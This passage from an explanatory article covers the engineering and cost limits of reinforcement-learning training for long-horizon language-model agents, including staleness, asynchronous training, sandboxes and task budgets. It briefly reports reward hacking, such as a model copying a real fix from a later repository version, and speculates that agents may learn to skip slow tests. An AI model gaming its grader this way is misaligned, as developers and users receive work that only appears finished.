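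On-policy distillation has the clearest record in released models, because Alibaba used it to train the smaller Qwen3 models. The published evidence for the other methods comes from research experiments. The largest model in the comparisons above had 32 billion parameters, and typical episodes ran to dozens of turns at most, far fewer than a multi-day project would take. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google disclose little about how they assign credit in training their current models, so outsiders cannot tell whether they use step-level methods or have found that large batches and equal credit for every step work well enough.

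## Why long episodes are hard to run in parallel

The episodes in a batch don't depend on one another, so with enough machines a trainer can generate thousands of them at once, but the work within an episode is mostly sequential. The model has to read each token before it can choose the next, and it can't respond to a test result until the test has finished. Updates are sequential too, because each starts from the parameters the previous one produced. More machines therefore allow larger batches but don't shorten an episode.

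### The ceiling on updates

Suppose training lasts 90 days, or 7.8 million seconds, and each update waits for a new batch of episodes from the current model. The number of updates is then at most

$$N_{\max} = \frac{T_{\text{run}}}{t_{\text{episode}}},$$

where $T_{\text{run}}$ is the length of the training run and $t_{\text{episode}}$ is the time one episode takes. This allows about 39,000 updates for the mathematics problem, 3,900 for the software repair and 39 for the multi-day project, even if scoring the episodes and updating the model take no time. The command-line experiments that compared critics with the group comparison used 200 updates. With multi-day projects, 200 updates would take 463 days.

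Spreading episodes over more machines hardly speeds up any single episode. A graphics processor (GPU) can compute the next token for many episodes at once in little more time than it needs for one. *PipelineRL* (Piché, Kamalloo et al., 2025) measured this for a 7-billion-parameter model on a single H100 GPU and found that total output grew almost in proportion to the number of episodes, up to about 128. Moving from 64 episodes per GPU to 32 therefore uses twice as many GPUs and saves little time. Even with unlimited machines, the speed of learning would depend on how fast the system can generate a single episode and how long the environment takes to respond.

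Faster generation raises the maximum number of updates. *GLM-5* (2026), the report on Zhipu AI's 744-billion-parameter model, describes two ways to speed up generation. The system generates episodes with 8-bit arithmetic and drafts several tokens at a time, which mainly helps the slowest episodes. But even a tenfold speed-up would allow only 390 updates for the multi-day project.

The extra machines can instead make each update more accurate, but increasing the batch size far beyond the noise scale adds little. Even the exact gradient is reliable only near the current parameters, so one large step can't replace ten small ones. Some skills also build on others. For example, a model that never runs the tests has no episodes that could teach it to interpret their results.

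A trainer can also split a large batch into several smaller ones and make an update with each. Eight updates per batch would bring the project's total to about 310 updates, but only the first update from each batch would use episodes from the current model. When Piché and colleagues tried this on mathematics problems, training became unstable at 32 updates per batch and diverged at 64.

### Waiting for the slowest episode

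The ceiling assumes that all episodes take equally long. In practice, a batch has to wait for its slowest episode, known as a straggler. Suppose 1% of episodes take ten times as long as the rest. A batch of 512 then has a 99.4% chance of containing at least one, so nearly every batch takes ten times as long as a typical episode. If each episode has its own slot on a machine, the slots are in use only 11% of the time.

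Chen, Cheang and Patel (2026), in *RL Systems Mind the Gap*, describe four training experiments on software tasks at the research firm SemiAnalysis. In one, between 3% and 8% of episodes reached the limit of 128,000 tokens, and one episode took 7,500 seconds, or about two hours. In another, the system started more episodes than it needed and stopped waiting once the batch was full. This shortened the wait, but the system discarded 60% of the episodes it started.

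All four systems overlapped generation and training to some extent, but the machines that update the model were still idle 30% to 74% of the time. Generation was the bottleneck in every case, though stragglers were only part of the reason. In the run with 74% idle time, the model solved 55% of the problems on every attempt. The group comparison provides no training signal for such problems, so the system filtered out much of what it generated.

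### Overlapping generation with training

If generating a batch takes 40 minutes and updating the model takes 20, alternating between them takes an hour per update. With separate machines for the two jobs, the system can generate the next batch while it trains on the last one, so each update takes 40 minutes, the length of the slower job. However, the episodes then come from a version of the model that is one update old, and a batch still isn't finished until its slowest episode ends.

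To avoid that wait, the system can pause unfinished episodes and resume them later with the updated model. *KnitTrans* (2026) calls this partial rollout and notes that it also works when generation and training take turns on the same machines. Resuming a software repair, like restarting one from the middle, requires the sandbox (the isolated computer where the agent runs its commands) to be as the agent left it. In the SemiAnalysis experiment with partial episodes, the researchers couldn't recover a sandbox that failed during a pause, so they counted the episode as a failure.

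The resumed model also starts with files that an earlier version left half edited. Its score depends on those edits, even though it might never have started them itself. Chen and colleagues suspect that this contributed to the low success rate in their experiment, but they didn't test it separately.

Fully asynchronous training removes the points where all machines wait for one another. Some machines generate episodes continuously, others update the model whenever a batch is ready, and the generating machines switch to each new version as it arrives. In PipelineRL, generation pauses only briefly to load the new parameters, then resumes the unfinished episodes. The beginning and end of an episode may therefore come from different model versions.

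In *AReaL*, Fu, Gao and colleagues (2025) compared an asynchronous system of this kind with a version that alternates between generation and training. They trained 1.5- and 7-billion-parameter models on mathematics problems and two larger models on programming problems. The two runs in each comparison used the same number of GPUs and updates.

| Model size | Alternating | Asynchronous | Speed-up | Final scores |
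|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 41.0 hours | 14.8 hours | 2.8 times | 42.0 and 42.2 |
| 7 billion | 57.7 hours | 25.4 hours | 2.3 times | 63.0 and 63.1 |
| 14 billion | 48.8 hours | 21.9 hours | 2.2 times | 56.7 and 58.1 |
| 32 billion | 51.1 hours | 31.1 hours | 1.6 times | 61.2 and 61.0 |

The speed-ups are somewhat smaller against verl, a widely used system that also alternates. Fu and colleagues estimate that verl would have taken 33.6 hours for the smallest model and 46.4 for the largest, which gives speed-ups of 2.3 and 1.5 times.

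Piché and colleagues found that, on 128 GPUs, PipelineRL learned about twice as fast as alternating training. Their alternating system made 32 updates per batch, and they partly estimated its speed from smaller tests. Both comparisons used reasoning problems without tools. In principle, asynchronous training should help more when episodes vary more in length, as they do in agent work.

Developers of large models have adopted the approach for agents, although few publish controlled comparisons. Zhipu AI trained GLM-5 asynchronously on more than 10,000 software tasks, plus terminal and search tasks, with over 1,000 episodes running at once. The *KAT-Coder-V2 Technical Report* (2026) credits interleaved generation and training with cutting the cost per sample by a factor of 2.8. The training system in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) ran more than 80 million episodes over twelve production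 jobs. At its largest, it had 8,576 GPUs for generating episodes, more than four-fifths of the total, and 1,920 for training.

### Correcting for an older model

The drawback of asynchronous training is staleness, the number of updates the model has received since it generated an episode. A stale episode shows how well an older model's choices worked. If the older model ran the tests first in 20% of its attempts and the current one does so in 40%, a stale batch contains half as many of these attempts as the current model would produce. Multiplying their contribution by 0.4/0.2 = 2 corrects for this. This factor is the importance ratio, $\pi_{\text{new}}/\pi_{\text{old}}$, which GRPO already applies to each token. If several versions of the model wrote parts of an episode, the system uses each token's probability under the version that wrote it as $\pi_{\text{old}}$.

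An exact correction also has to account for earlier choices, because the current model might never have reached the same situation. The weight for token $t$ is then the product of all the ratios up to that point. Cai, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Trajectory-Aware Policy Optimization*, calculate how quickly this product becomes unusable. If the logarithms of the ratios are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ, the variance of the product after $t$ tokens is

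$$e^{t\sigma^2} - 1.$$

With σ = 0.01, meaning that the two models' probabilities typically differ by about 1%, the variance is 1.7 after 10,000 tokens and about 22,000 after 100,000. The effective sample size is the number of fresh episodes that would be as informative as the weighted stale ones. Here it equals the number of stale episodes divided by $e^{t\sigma^2}$. At the end of a mathematics problem, 100 stale episodes are as informative as about 37 fresh ones. At the end of a software repair, matching one fresh episode takes about 22,000 stale ones, and for the multi-day project that number has more than 400 digits. These figures are rough because real ratios are not independent, but exact correction is clearly impractical for long episodes.

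Practical systems therefore usually correct each token separately and ignore how likely the current model was to produce the earlier text. This keeps the variance low but introduces bias, which grows as the model changes. They also limit the ratios used in the correction. Piché and colleagues cap them at 5, and Zhipu AI restricts them to a band around 1 when training GLM-5. Zhipu AI also resets the optimiser, which carries information from one update to the next, whenever the generating machines receive new parameters.

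Cai and colleagues instead take the $t$-th root of the product, a kind of average ratio over the text so far, and narrow the permitted band as the text gets longer. The correction is no longer exact, but its variance shrinks with length. Their method's average scores on mathematics were up to 48% higher than those of the group comparison, which eventually collapsed as answers grew longer. They tested it on mathematics and programming problems, not on agents that use tools.

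AReaL changes the reference point for clipping. In ordinary PPO, that point is the model that generated the episode. If that model is several updates old, clipping holds the new model back towards a worse version of itself. Fu and colleagues separate the two roles by maximising

$$\frac{\pi_{\text{recent}}}{\pi_{\text{old}}} \min\bigl(u_t A_t,\ \text{clip}(u_t,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\, A_t\bigr), \qquad u_t = \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}}{\pi_{\text{recent}}}.$$

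The fraction at the front corrects for the age of the episode. The clipping now limits how far the new model can move from a recent one, which in practice is the model just before the current training step.

### How much staleness training tolerates

Fu and colleagues tested this change by training a 1.5-billion-parameter model with different limits on staleness. These are its scores on AIME 2024, the mathematics contest:

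| Maximum staleness | Ordinary PPO | With the separate reference model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 42.0 | not applicable |
| 1 | 41.8 | 42.1 |
| 2 | 40.0 | 41.8 |
| 4 | 23.3 | 42.2 |
| 8 | 35.7 | 41.0 |
| 16 | 35.8 | 38.7 |
| No limit | 34.0 | 36.9 |

With the separate reference model, a limit of eight lowered performance by only about one point. Each figure comes from a single run, which may explain why ordinary PPO did worse with a limit of four than with a limit of eight.

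Other developers have also arrived at a staleness limit of eight updates. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) found no difference between limits of four and eight with PipelineRL and made eight the default. In their talk *Scaling to Long Horizons* (2026), Taylor and Taylor report that up to eight updates of staleness is normally acceptable in training at their company, General Reasoning.

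Eight is not a general limit, because updates vary in size and AReaL counts training steps that each contain several updates. In one PipelineRL run, training remained stable even though some tokens were more than 50,000 samples old, or about 49 updates at 1,024 episodes each. Only the early tokens of an episode were that old, since newer versions of the model generated the later ones. Measured by effective sample size, the data were about as fresh as in alternating training with eight updates per batch.

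*Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (2026) divides staleness into the part that builds up while the model writes an episode and the part that builds up while the finished episode waits for the trainer. Better scheduling can reduce the waiting, but the rest depends on how long the episode takes. Piché and colleagues give the maximum as

$$g_{\max} = \left\lceil \frac{t_{\text{episode}}}{t_{\text{update}}} \right\rceil,$$

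where $t_{\text{update}}$ is the time between updates and the brackets mean rounding up. If training tolerates a staleness of eight, it can make at most eight updates while an episode runs. This raises the ceiling on updates by a factor of eight. The table also shows what would happen if the trainer made an update every ten minutes with batches of 512 episodes:

| Task | Most updates in 90 days, staleness up to 8 | Staleness at one update per 10 minutes | Episodes running at once |
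|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics problem | 310,000 | 1 | 170 |
| Software repair | 31,000 | 4 | 1,700 |
| Multi-day project | 310 | 334 | 171,000 |

For the mathematics problem, the trainer's own speed would probably set the minimum time between updates. For the software repair, the trainer can update every ten minutes without exceeding a staleness of eight. For the project, it would have to wait nearly seven hours between updates. Taylor and Taylor likewise argue that even asynchronous training would have to stop and wait for episodes lasting weeks. With two-week episodes, a 90-day run would allow about 50 updates.

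The last column shows a further problem. A GPU has to store intermediate results for all the text in an episode's current context, so memory limits how many episodes it can run at once. If the average context is ten times as long, only about a tenth as many fit. Training on long episodes therefore requires running more episodes at once, even though each GPU can hold fewer of them. Summarising old text keeps the context from growing indefinitely, but it doesn't limit how many episodes must be in progress.

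### A bias towards quick actions

Asynchronous training can also bias a model toward whatever finishes quickly. *Reinforcement Learning for Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (Yang, He-Yueya and Liang, 2026) reports this effect in a 3-billion-parameter model trained to write programs for data-science competitions. A program might run for a second or for many minutes, depending on its method. On one text-classification task, the model settled on a simple logistic regression that ran in under a second and scored 0.64, although a slower random forest scored 0.65.

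Their explanation is that the trainer sees more results from quick actions. Over a period $T$, they estimate the number of samples of action $x$ as

$$n_x \approx \frac{\pi(x \mid s)\, T}{\Delta t_x},$$

where $\Delta t_x$ is how long the action takes. Suppose most programs crash, but two kinds work and the model writes them equally often. One takes a minute and has an advantage of +0.1, while the other takes ten minutes and has an advantage of +0.3. According to the formula, the trainer receives ten quick results for every slow one, so the quick program gets a total of 1.0 for every 0.3 that the slow one gets. The duration-aware correction multiplies each advantage by the time the action took. The totals become 1.0 and 3.0, which restores the original ratio of one to three.

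The formula applies only when machines divide their time between the two programs in proportion to the model's probabilities. A machine that runs each program to the end before starting another would complete both kinds equally often, and slow programs would only reduce the total number completed. The bias would then come from slow programs that time out, miss the batch or become too stale to use. Multiplying by duration can make up for some of these losses, but it can't recover information from attempts that never reach the trainer. If no slow attempts are lost, this correction gives them too much weight.

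In the experiments, the correction improved the best solutions by 3.85% on average. On one task, the model moved from logistic regression to gradient boosting, a slower method, and its score rose from 0.62 to 0.67. Average running times still fell during training. Yang and colleagues attribute this partly to good programs often being fast. The evidence comes from one small model and 12 competitions.

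The same bias could affect longer tasks. The system that discarded 60% of its episodes kept the ones that finished first, so it probably removed many of the most thorough attempts along with the stalled ones. An agent trained this way might learn to skip a slow test suite even when running it would improve the result.

### Delays from sandboxes and tools

Every episode of agent work needs at least one sandbox. In *The Rollout Infrastructure Tax in Coding-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Graviet, Pešut and colleagues at Daytona, which sells sandboxes, measured the delays that four kinds of sandbox add, excluding the model's computation and the scoring. The time from requesting a sandbox to running the first command varied by a factor of up to 110, with hosted sandboxes fastest and cloud virtual machines slowest. On a more realistic task, which included copying a code repository and running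 tests, the difference between those two shrank to a factor of 1.9.

An episode of 150 actions took 23.4 seconds with the fastest kind and 42.5 seconds with the slowest. Over a million episodes, the difference comes to about 5,300 hours of machine time, but it adds little to the length of a single episode. Even the slowest kind averaged about 0.3 seconds per action, whereas a model generating 50 tokens per second needs 40 seconds to write a turn of 2,000 tokens.

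Data from Amazon suggest that sandboxes usually wait for the model more than the model waits for them. *Sandman* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) recorded 122 training runs on software repairs, which created 3.1 million sandboxes in two weeks. In the sampled episodes, a sandbox spent 74% to 91% of its lifetime waiting for the model's next action.

The machines updating the model also spent much of their time waiting for episodes, between 65% and 78% in three of the four groups of runs. Yan and colleagues examined the episodes that ended these waits, in one of those groups and in three controlled experiments. Getting a sandbox for the agent took at most 0.9% of the time per update. Getting a fresh one for the final tests took 4.5% to 6.8%, and running the tests took 8% to 11%, or 38% in an experiment that ran two test suites. Preparing the test sandboxes in advance cut the typical wait for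 one from 6.2 seconds to 0.12 seconds, but in three pairs of runs it did not clearly speed up training once training was under way.

These percentages describe systems that are working normally. Sandboxes can also cause stragglers when too many episodes start together or a shared service fails. In the fourth group of Amazon runs, sandboxes were available for only about 70% of attempts to start an agent. In one SemiAnalysis experiment, 960 simultaneous episodes exceeded the researchers' account limits with the sandbox provider, and some sandboxes took an hour to start. *LEGO-RL* (2026) found that setting up sandboxes and checking results took little time on average but occasionally caused long delays.

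Well-run services can still support many sandboxes. Amazon ran 11,858 small ones at once in a test, and *Kimi-Dev* (2025) describes a system for more than 10,000. That capacity would be enough for software repairs at the rate in the table above, but not for 171,000 multi-day projects.

### Games and tasks that run in real time

Asynchronous training worked on long video games before it was used for language models. OpenAI Five, which reached superhuman performance at the team game Dota 2 in 2019, trained with asynchronous PPO, as Piché and colleagues note. A match involves thousands of actions but usually lasts less than an hour, because a small network can choose several actions per second. It takes about as long as the software repair, which has only about 50 turns. The game was also a program, so OpenAI could run many copies at once.

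A simulator can also compress time. In KellyBench, a test from General Reasoning, agents bet on a season of English football using historical data. The season covers a year, but the agent doesn't wait for the matches, so an episode takes only as long as the agent's work and computation.

Many useful tasks have no such simulator. The agent may have to wait for a laboratory experiment, a customer's reply or the training of another AI model, and running a thousand copies of the task in parallel doesn't shorten any of these waits. Suppose the multi-day project includes two eight-hour experiments, during which the agent has nothing else to do. An episode then takes about three days, and a 90-day run allows 30 updates on fresh episodes. If the model generated text ten times as fast, an episode would still take nearly 22 hours, and the run would allow 100 updates instead of the 390 possible without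 the experiments. Bootstrapping would let training continue during the wait, but the updates would depend on a critic's prediction of the experiments' results.

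## What longer tasks cost, and why a fixed budget favours short ones

Time spent waiting for episodes to finish limits how many updates a training run can make. The budget limits how many episodes it can collect, because developers pay for every token of an episode, whether or not the attempt succeeds.

### The price of one task

The compute cost of training on a task is roughly

$$\text{cost} = \text{tokens per episode} \times \text{price per token} \times \text{episodes per use} \times \text{uses}.$$

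A use is one training run that includes the task. With the group comparison, the number of episodes per use equals the group size.

Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025) estimate the compute cost of training on one task in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, published in August 2025 by Mechanize, a company that builds and sells training tasks. They start from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs on which an attempt averaged about 20,000 tokens. In their experience, the tasks that leading developers trained on had already reached 100,000 tokens. Lengths were growing about fivefold a year, so they assume 500,000 tokens for the near future. They use xAI's price for Grok 4 output, $15 per million tokens, and a group of 64 attempts per task, as in the training of DeepSeek-R1. One attempt then costs $7.50, and a group costs $480. Developers reuse tasks in several research and production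 runs, and five uses bring the total to $2,400.

Erdil and colleagues conclude that developers should pay far more for each task. If training on a task costs $2,400 in compute, it makes little sense to save money by buying a poor task for $100. Their company profits if developers accept this argument, but anyone can check the arithmetic.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, gives a lower estimate in Redwood Research's *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up*. He guesses that a long episode costs $0.10 to $1 and that a developer runs 100 to 1,000 of them per task, for a total of $10 to $1,000. The higher estimate's five groups of 64 make 320 episodes, which is within Greenblatt's range, so the two estimates differ in the price of an episode.

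Part of the difference comes from the price per token. Developers charge customers more than the hardware costs to run, perhaps three times as much. Erdil and colleagues use the customer price because compute spent on training could have served customers instead, but this holds only if customers would have bought that compute. The rest of the difference comes from episode length. At a third of Grok 4's price, an episode of 500,000 tokens costs $2.50 and one of 100,000 tokens costs $0.50, which is in the middle of Greenblatt's range. His figures are therefore plausible for a run that mixes tasks of different sizes, while Mechanize's fit the longest software tasks better.

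Neither estimate counts the compute for updating the model separately. The largest Beam training job described earlier used 22% as many machines to update the model as to generate episodes, so counting it would add about a fifth.

Prices have since moved in both directions. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* lists $40 per million output tokens for GPT-6.2 Astra, the same as the price in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. At the low end, DeepSeek charges 4 yuan per million output tokens for V4.1 Flash outside peak hours and twice that at peak, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek formally launches V4.1 Flash, routes V4 Pro requests to Flash* (2026). The blog post *DeepSeek v4.1 Flash is here with a new price* gives the dollar prices as $0.60 and $1.20. For the three example tasks, a group of 64 episodes costs:

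| Task | At $15 per million tokens | At $40 | At $0.60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics problem | $9.60 | $25.60 | $0.38 |
| Software repair | $96 | $256 | $3.84 |
| Multi-day project | $9,600 | $25,600 | $384 |

The choice of model affects cost nearly as much as the length of the task does. A group of projects on the cheap model costs only 1.5 times as much as a group of repairs on the expensive ones. On any one model, though, the project costs a thousand times as much as the mathematics problem. The calculations below use a price of $15 per million tokens.

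### Rereading a long context

A token late in an episode costs more than an early one, because the model has to take all the earlier text into account. The formula omits this difference. Providers cache intermediate results for text the model has already processed and charge a reduced price for reusing them. For GPT-6.2 Astra, that price is $0.40 per million tokens.

Small as it is, this charge applies to the whole context at every turn. If each turn adds 2,000 tokens, the number of cached tokens read over $n$ turns is

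$$2{,}000 \times \frac{n(n-1)}{2},$$

which grows with the square of the number of turns. The 50-turn software repair reads 2.45 million cached tokens for $0.98, compared with $4 for writing 100,000 tokens at the output price. The project has 5,000 turns. If nothing ever left the context, it would read 25 billion cached tokens for about $10,000, compared with $400 for the output.

No current model would do this. GPT-6 Astra's context window holds about 1.05 million tokens, which the project would fill after 525 turns. If the agent summarised its history often enough to keep the context at 100,000 tokens on average, cache reads would cost $200, half as much as the output. Summarising makes the cost grow in proportion to length again, but the agent may lose something it needs later.

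DeepSeek (2026) writes that cache charges often make up a large share of what agents cost, and that V4.1 Flash stores its cache in a quarter of the GPU memory its predecessor needed. Some providers also charge extra for long contexts. According to OpenAI's developer page *GPT-6 Astra*, a request with more than 272,000 input tokens is charged at twice the usual rate for input and 1.5 times the usual rate for output. But Anthropic's rate card for the Claude 5.1 models lists a single price for all context lengths. A developer training its own model doesn't pay these charges, but it must provide the memory and computation they cover.

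### When the batch has to grow too

A longer task can also require more episodes per update. If noise grows as fast as the variance bound discussed earlier allows while the true gradient stays the same size, the batch has to grow in proportion to episode length, and tokens per update grow with the square of the length. Starting from 512 episodes per update for the mathematics problem, the costs are:

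| Task | Cost of an update with 512 episodes | Episodes if the batch grows with length | Cost of an update with the larger batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics problem | $77 | 512 | $77 |
| Software repair | $768 | 5,120 | $7,680 |
| Multi-day project | $76,800 | 512,000 | $77 million |

At the last price, 200 updates would cost about $15 billion, close to the $19 billion that OpenAI was projected to spend on compute for research and development in 2026. Barber and Denain quote that projection in the newsletter of the research group Epoch AI.

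The quadratic estimate rests on an upper bound, so the actual noise may grow more slowly. A developer whose batches are already well above the noise scale can also lengthen its tasks somewhat before accuracy suffers. Better credit assignment directly reduces the compute needed. In the command-line experiments of Wei and colleagues, a critic with 128 episodes per batch did about as well as the group comparison with 512, which would cut the number of tokens per update to a quarter. Partial credit can help even more when the alternative is a single score for getting everything right. With such a score, the required batch can grow exponentially with the number of steps, and the quadratic estimate would be too low.

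### Building and grading the tasks

Someone also has to make the tasks. Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at companies that build training environments and at AI developers that use them. An environment is the software the agent works in, such as a code repository or a copy of a website. Each task adds an instruction and a grader.

Most mathematics problems need no environment. A simple replica of a website costs about $20,000, and one interviewee estimated around $300,000 for a high-quality copy of a product as complex as Slack, the workplace messaging service. One such environment can support hundreds of tasks, whereas software repairs often need a new repository for each task. Several interviewees said that a task usually costs $200 to $2,000, and that complex software tasks can cost $20,000, though rarely. Exclusive rights multiply the price by four or five.

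Building a task is a one-time cost, and including it narrows the cost gap between short and long tasks. Suppose a software repair costs $1,000 to build and a multi-day project costs $20,000, and each is used for five groups of 64 attempts. Compute adds $480 for the repair and $48,000 for the project, bringing the totals to $1,480 and $68,000. The project costs about 46 times as much as the repair in total, compared with 100 times as much for compute alone.

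The cost of testing, however, favours short tasks. The interviewees' main worry was reward hacking, in which the model gets a high score without doing the task. For example, a model asked to repair software may look up the real fix in a later version of the repository. One founder said that closing such loopholes takes many rounds of checking, and each round requires running the model on the task. Each group of test runs costs almost nothing for a mathematics problem but $9,600 for the project.

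The task must also have the right difficulty. Several interviewees wanted the model to pass at least 2% to 3% of the time, or at least once in 64 or 128 attempts. But a model with a 2% success rate has a 27% chance of failing all 64 attempts, and then the developer can't tell whether the task is hard or impossible. The usual remedy is to have a second expert solve the task without seeing the answer. Greenblatt assumes that an hour of a decent software engineer's time costs about $100. At that rate, checking a task that takes a person a working week costs about $4,000.

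When no program can check the result, grading becomes expensive because every episode needs its own review. Suppose an expert needs three hours to review a finished project. At $100 an hour, grading a group of 64 projects costs $19,200, twice as much as generating them. A language model can grade against a written list of criteria for much less, but it may give high scores to work that an expert would reject. Software tests have a similar weakness. One researcher told Barber and Denain that many solutions can pass the tests even though some are better engineering than others.

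The interviewees saw quality control as the main obstacle to producing more tasks. Finding experts was easier than managing them and checking their work. Spending on environments is still far below spending on compute. In 2025 Anthropic reportedly discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over a year. Greenblatt calculates that $1 billion would buy 10 million environments at $100 each or 100,000 at $10,000 each.

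### What a fixed budget buys

Suppose a developer has $1 million for generating episodes and updates the model after every 512:

| Task | Scores | Tasks with 64 attempts each | Updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics problem | 6.7 million | 104,000 | 13,000 |
| Software repair | 670,000 | 10,400 | 1,300 |
| Multi-day project | 6,700 | 104 | 13 |

For the same money, short tasks provide more scores, a wider range of problems and more updates. They are also cheaper to check, and their results arrive sooner. Longer tasks are hard to justify while training on short ones still improves the model in the ways the developer wants.

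How a developer divides its episodes makes a difference too. Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *IsoCompute Playbook*, write the number of episodes in a training run as

$$C = B_p \times n \times M,$$

where $B_p$ is the number of problems per batch, $n$ is the number of attempts at each problem and $M$ is the number of updates. They varied all three in training runs on mathematics that used about 120,000 hours on Nvidia H200 chips. Small groups brought quick gains that soon levelled off, while larger groups improved the model for longer. The best group size therefore rose with the budget, up to a limit. In the runs with 32 problems per batch, groups of more than 512 brought no further benefit, and the limit was lower for hard problems.

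Cheng and colleagues also found that extra attempts mainly made the model more reliable on easy problems, which it initially solved 30% to 60% of the time. On hard problems, which it solved at most about 6% of the time, extra attempts helped it find rare successes that it could then learn from.

Long tasks have a low success rate, which favours large groups of attempts, but a fixed budget buys few episodes, which favours small groups. A single batch of 32 problems with 512 attempts each has 16,384 episodes, more than twice as many as $1 million buys for the project. With eight projects per batch, cutting each group from 64 attempts to eight would allow 104 updates instead of 13. But at a 2% success rate, only 15% of the groups of eight would contain a pass, compared with 73% of the groups of 64. Cheng and colleagues studied single-turn mathematics, so their exact limits may not apply to agents,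 but episodes would still be scarce.

### What would tip the balance

The usual reason for moving to longer tasks is that the model has mastered the short ones. As success approaches 100%, fewer groups contain both a pass and a failure, so each useful group costs more:

$$\text{cost per mixed group} = \frac{\text{cost per group}}{P(\text{mixed})}.$$

With 64 attempts at each mathematics problem, a mixed group costs about $20 when the model passes 99% of the time and $155 when it passes 99.9%. For projects with a 2% success rate, a mixed group costs about $13,200, a price the mathematics problems would reach only at a success rate of about 99.999%.

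Developers replace short tasks long before then. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees suggested discarding a task once the model passes it about 70% of the time. The developer can replace it with a harder short task, so mastering one set of short tasks doesn't by itself make long tasks a better use of the budget. Long tasks become a better use of it when the available short tasks no longer improve the model at the work the developer cares about. One founder reported that mathematics problems are easy to make, but that training on them carries over less well to other abilities.

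Falling token prices make short and long tasks cheaper by the same factor, so they don't change the comparison on their own. But a developer that can then afford ten times as many episodes will use up the gains from its short tasks sooner and have money left for longer ones. The comparison changes with improvements that apply mainly to long tasks, such as finer credit assignment, a higher initial success rate, and graders that can check a project without an expert. If a critic cut the number of episodes needed to train on a project to a quarter, the project's price would fall from 1,000 times that of a mathematics problem to about 250 times.

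The balance seems to be shifting toward longer tasks. Barber and Denain found growing interest in them in software and office work, and the episodes in Mechanize's estimate were already five times as long as those on SWE-bench Verified. The tasks that count as short have therefore been getting longer. The allocation argument explains why developers lengthen them gradually instead of going straight to projects that take days.

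### Diminishing returns from more training

The comparison of tasks so far has assumed a given budget. But as Ord argues in *How Well Does RL Scale?*, the budget may stop growing if additional reinforcement learning brings too little improvement.

His main evidence is a pair of charts that OpenAI published with o1, its first reasoning model. One plots the model's score on a mathematics contest against training compute, and the other plots it against the compute used to answer. A hundredfold increase in answering compute raised the score from about 20% to 80%, while a hundredfold increase in reinforcement learning compute raised it only from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, going from 20% to 80% would take a 10,000-fold increase in training compute. A later OpenAI chart, covering o1 and its successor o3, fits the same trend: a 10,000-fold increase in training compute raised the score from about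 26% to 88%.

Ord extends the comparison to pretraining. Each step from GPT-1 to GPT-4 used about 100 times as much pretraining compute as the last. Two earlier estimates equate such a step with a thousandfold increase in the compute used to answer, so matching it would take a millionfold increase in reinforcement-learning compute.

These increases added little to total training compute at first because reinforcement learning used so little of it. If it starts at 1% of the pretraining compute, three successive tenfold increases take the total from 1.01 times the pretraining compute to 1.1, then 2, then 11. The first increase adds 9% to the total, and the third multiplies it by 5.5. xAI indicated in July 2025 that Grok 4 used equal compute for pretraining and reinforcement learning. *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, the paper version of Ord's argument, allows for another tenfold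 or hundredfold increase before further scaling adds heavily to total compute.

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) accepts much of this but considers the evidence thin. The slopes come from a few points on charts whose compute axes had no numbers, although Ord's paper later reproduced a version with relative numbers. Better algorithms can also change the slope. In one comparison at a much smaller scale, an improved training method gained more than twice as much from each increase in compute as GRPO did. OpenAI also had little reason to save compute while reinforcement learning was a small part of the cost.

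Epoch AI adds that the cost of using a model at a given level of ability falls very roughly five- to tenfold each year. On FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems, reaching about 27% took 43 million output tokens with one OpenAI model in April 2025 and 5 million with another in December. The newer model cost more per token, so the total cost fell only about threefold. More recently, OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra outscored GPT-6 Astra on a test of multistep professional work at less than a third of the cost. Such savings make long answers cheaper for users and long episodes cheaper for trainers, but they don't show that the returns to reinforcement learning have improved.

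Another objection concerns Ord's explanation. He notes that poor scaling fits with how little information a pass-or-fail score provides per token. But a constant inefficiency only shifts a scaling curve and doesn't flatten it. If the score rises as $a + b \log C$ with compute $C$, a method that needs $k$ times as much compute for the same result follows

$$a + b \log \frac{C}{k} = (a - b \log k) + b \log C.$$

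The curve starts lower, but each tenfold increase in compute adds as much as before. The slope falls only if the inefficiency gets worse as training continues.

Lengthening episodes during training would make scores rise more slowly with compute. In the training of DeepSeek-R1-Zero, answers grew fairly steadily from about 500 to about 9,000 tokens. If episode length grows in proportion to the number of episodes $N$ already completed, total compute $C$ grows as $N^2$, so a hundredfold increase in compute allows only ten times as many episodes. If the score depends on $\log N$, its slope against $\log C$ is then half what it would have been at constant length. More generally, if length grows as $N^m$, the slope is divided by $m + 1$. Steady growth would therefore explain a factor of two. Ord's comparison with pretraining implies a factor of three, because a millionfold increase in compute spans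 three times as many powers of ten as a hundredfold one. Something else would have to account for the difference.

One possible cause is a shortage of good tasks. A model trained repeatedly on the same tasks learns things specific to them and improves less on others. Spending more on new tasks would counter this, which is a better reason for Mechanize's advice than matching the price of a task to the compute used on it. Keeping episodes short would also preserve the slope, but it might defeat the purpose of the training. Ord attributes most of the improvement in early reasoning models to their ability to use longer chains of reasoning.

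### Cotra's forecast

The idea that long tasks could make training unaffordable predates today's reasoning models. Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, estimated the compute needed to train transformative AI, meaning AI that could speed up economic growth about tenfold. Her main formula was

$$\text{training compute} = F \times H \times K P^{\alpha}.$$

$F$ is the computation the model performs per second of experience at human speed, and $K P^{\alpha}$ is the number of data points needed to train a model with $P$ parameters. $H$ is the effective horizon length, the amount of experience in one data point. Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors* describes it as the data needed to tell whether a small change to the model made it better or worse.

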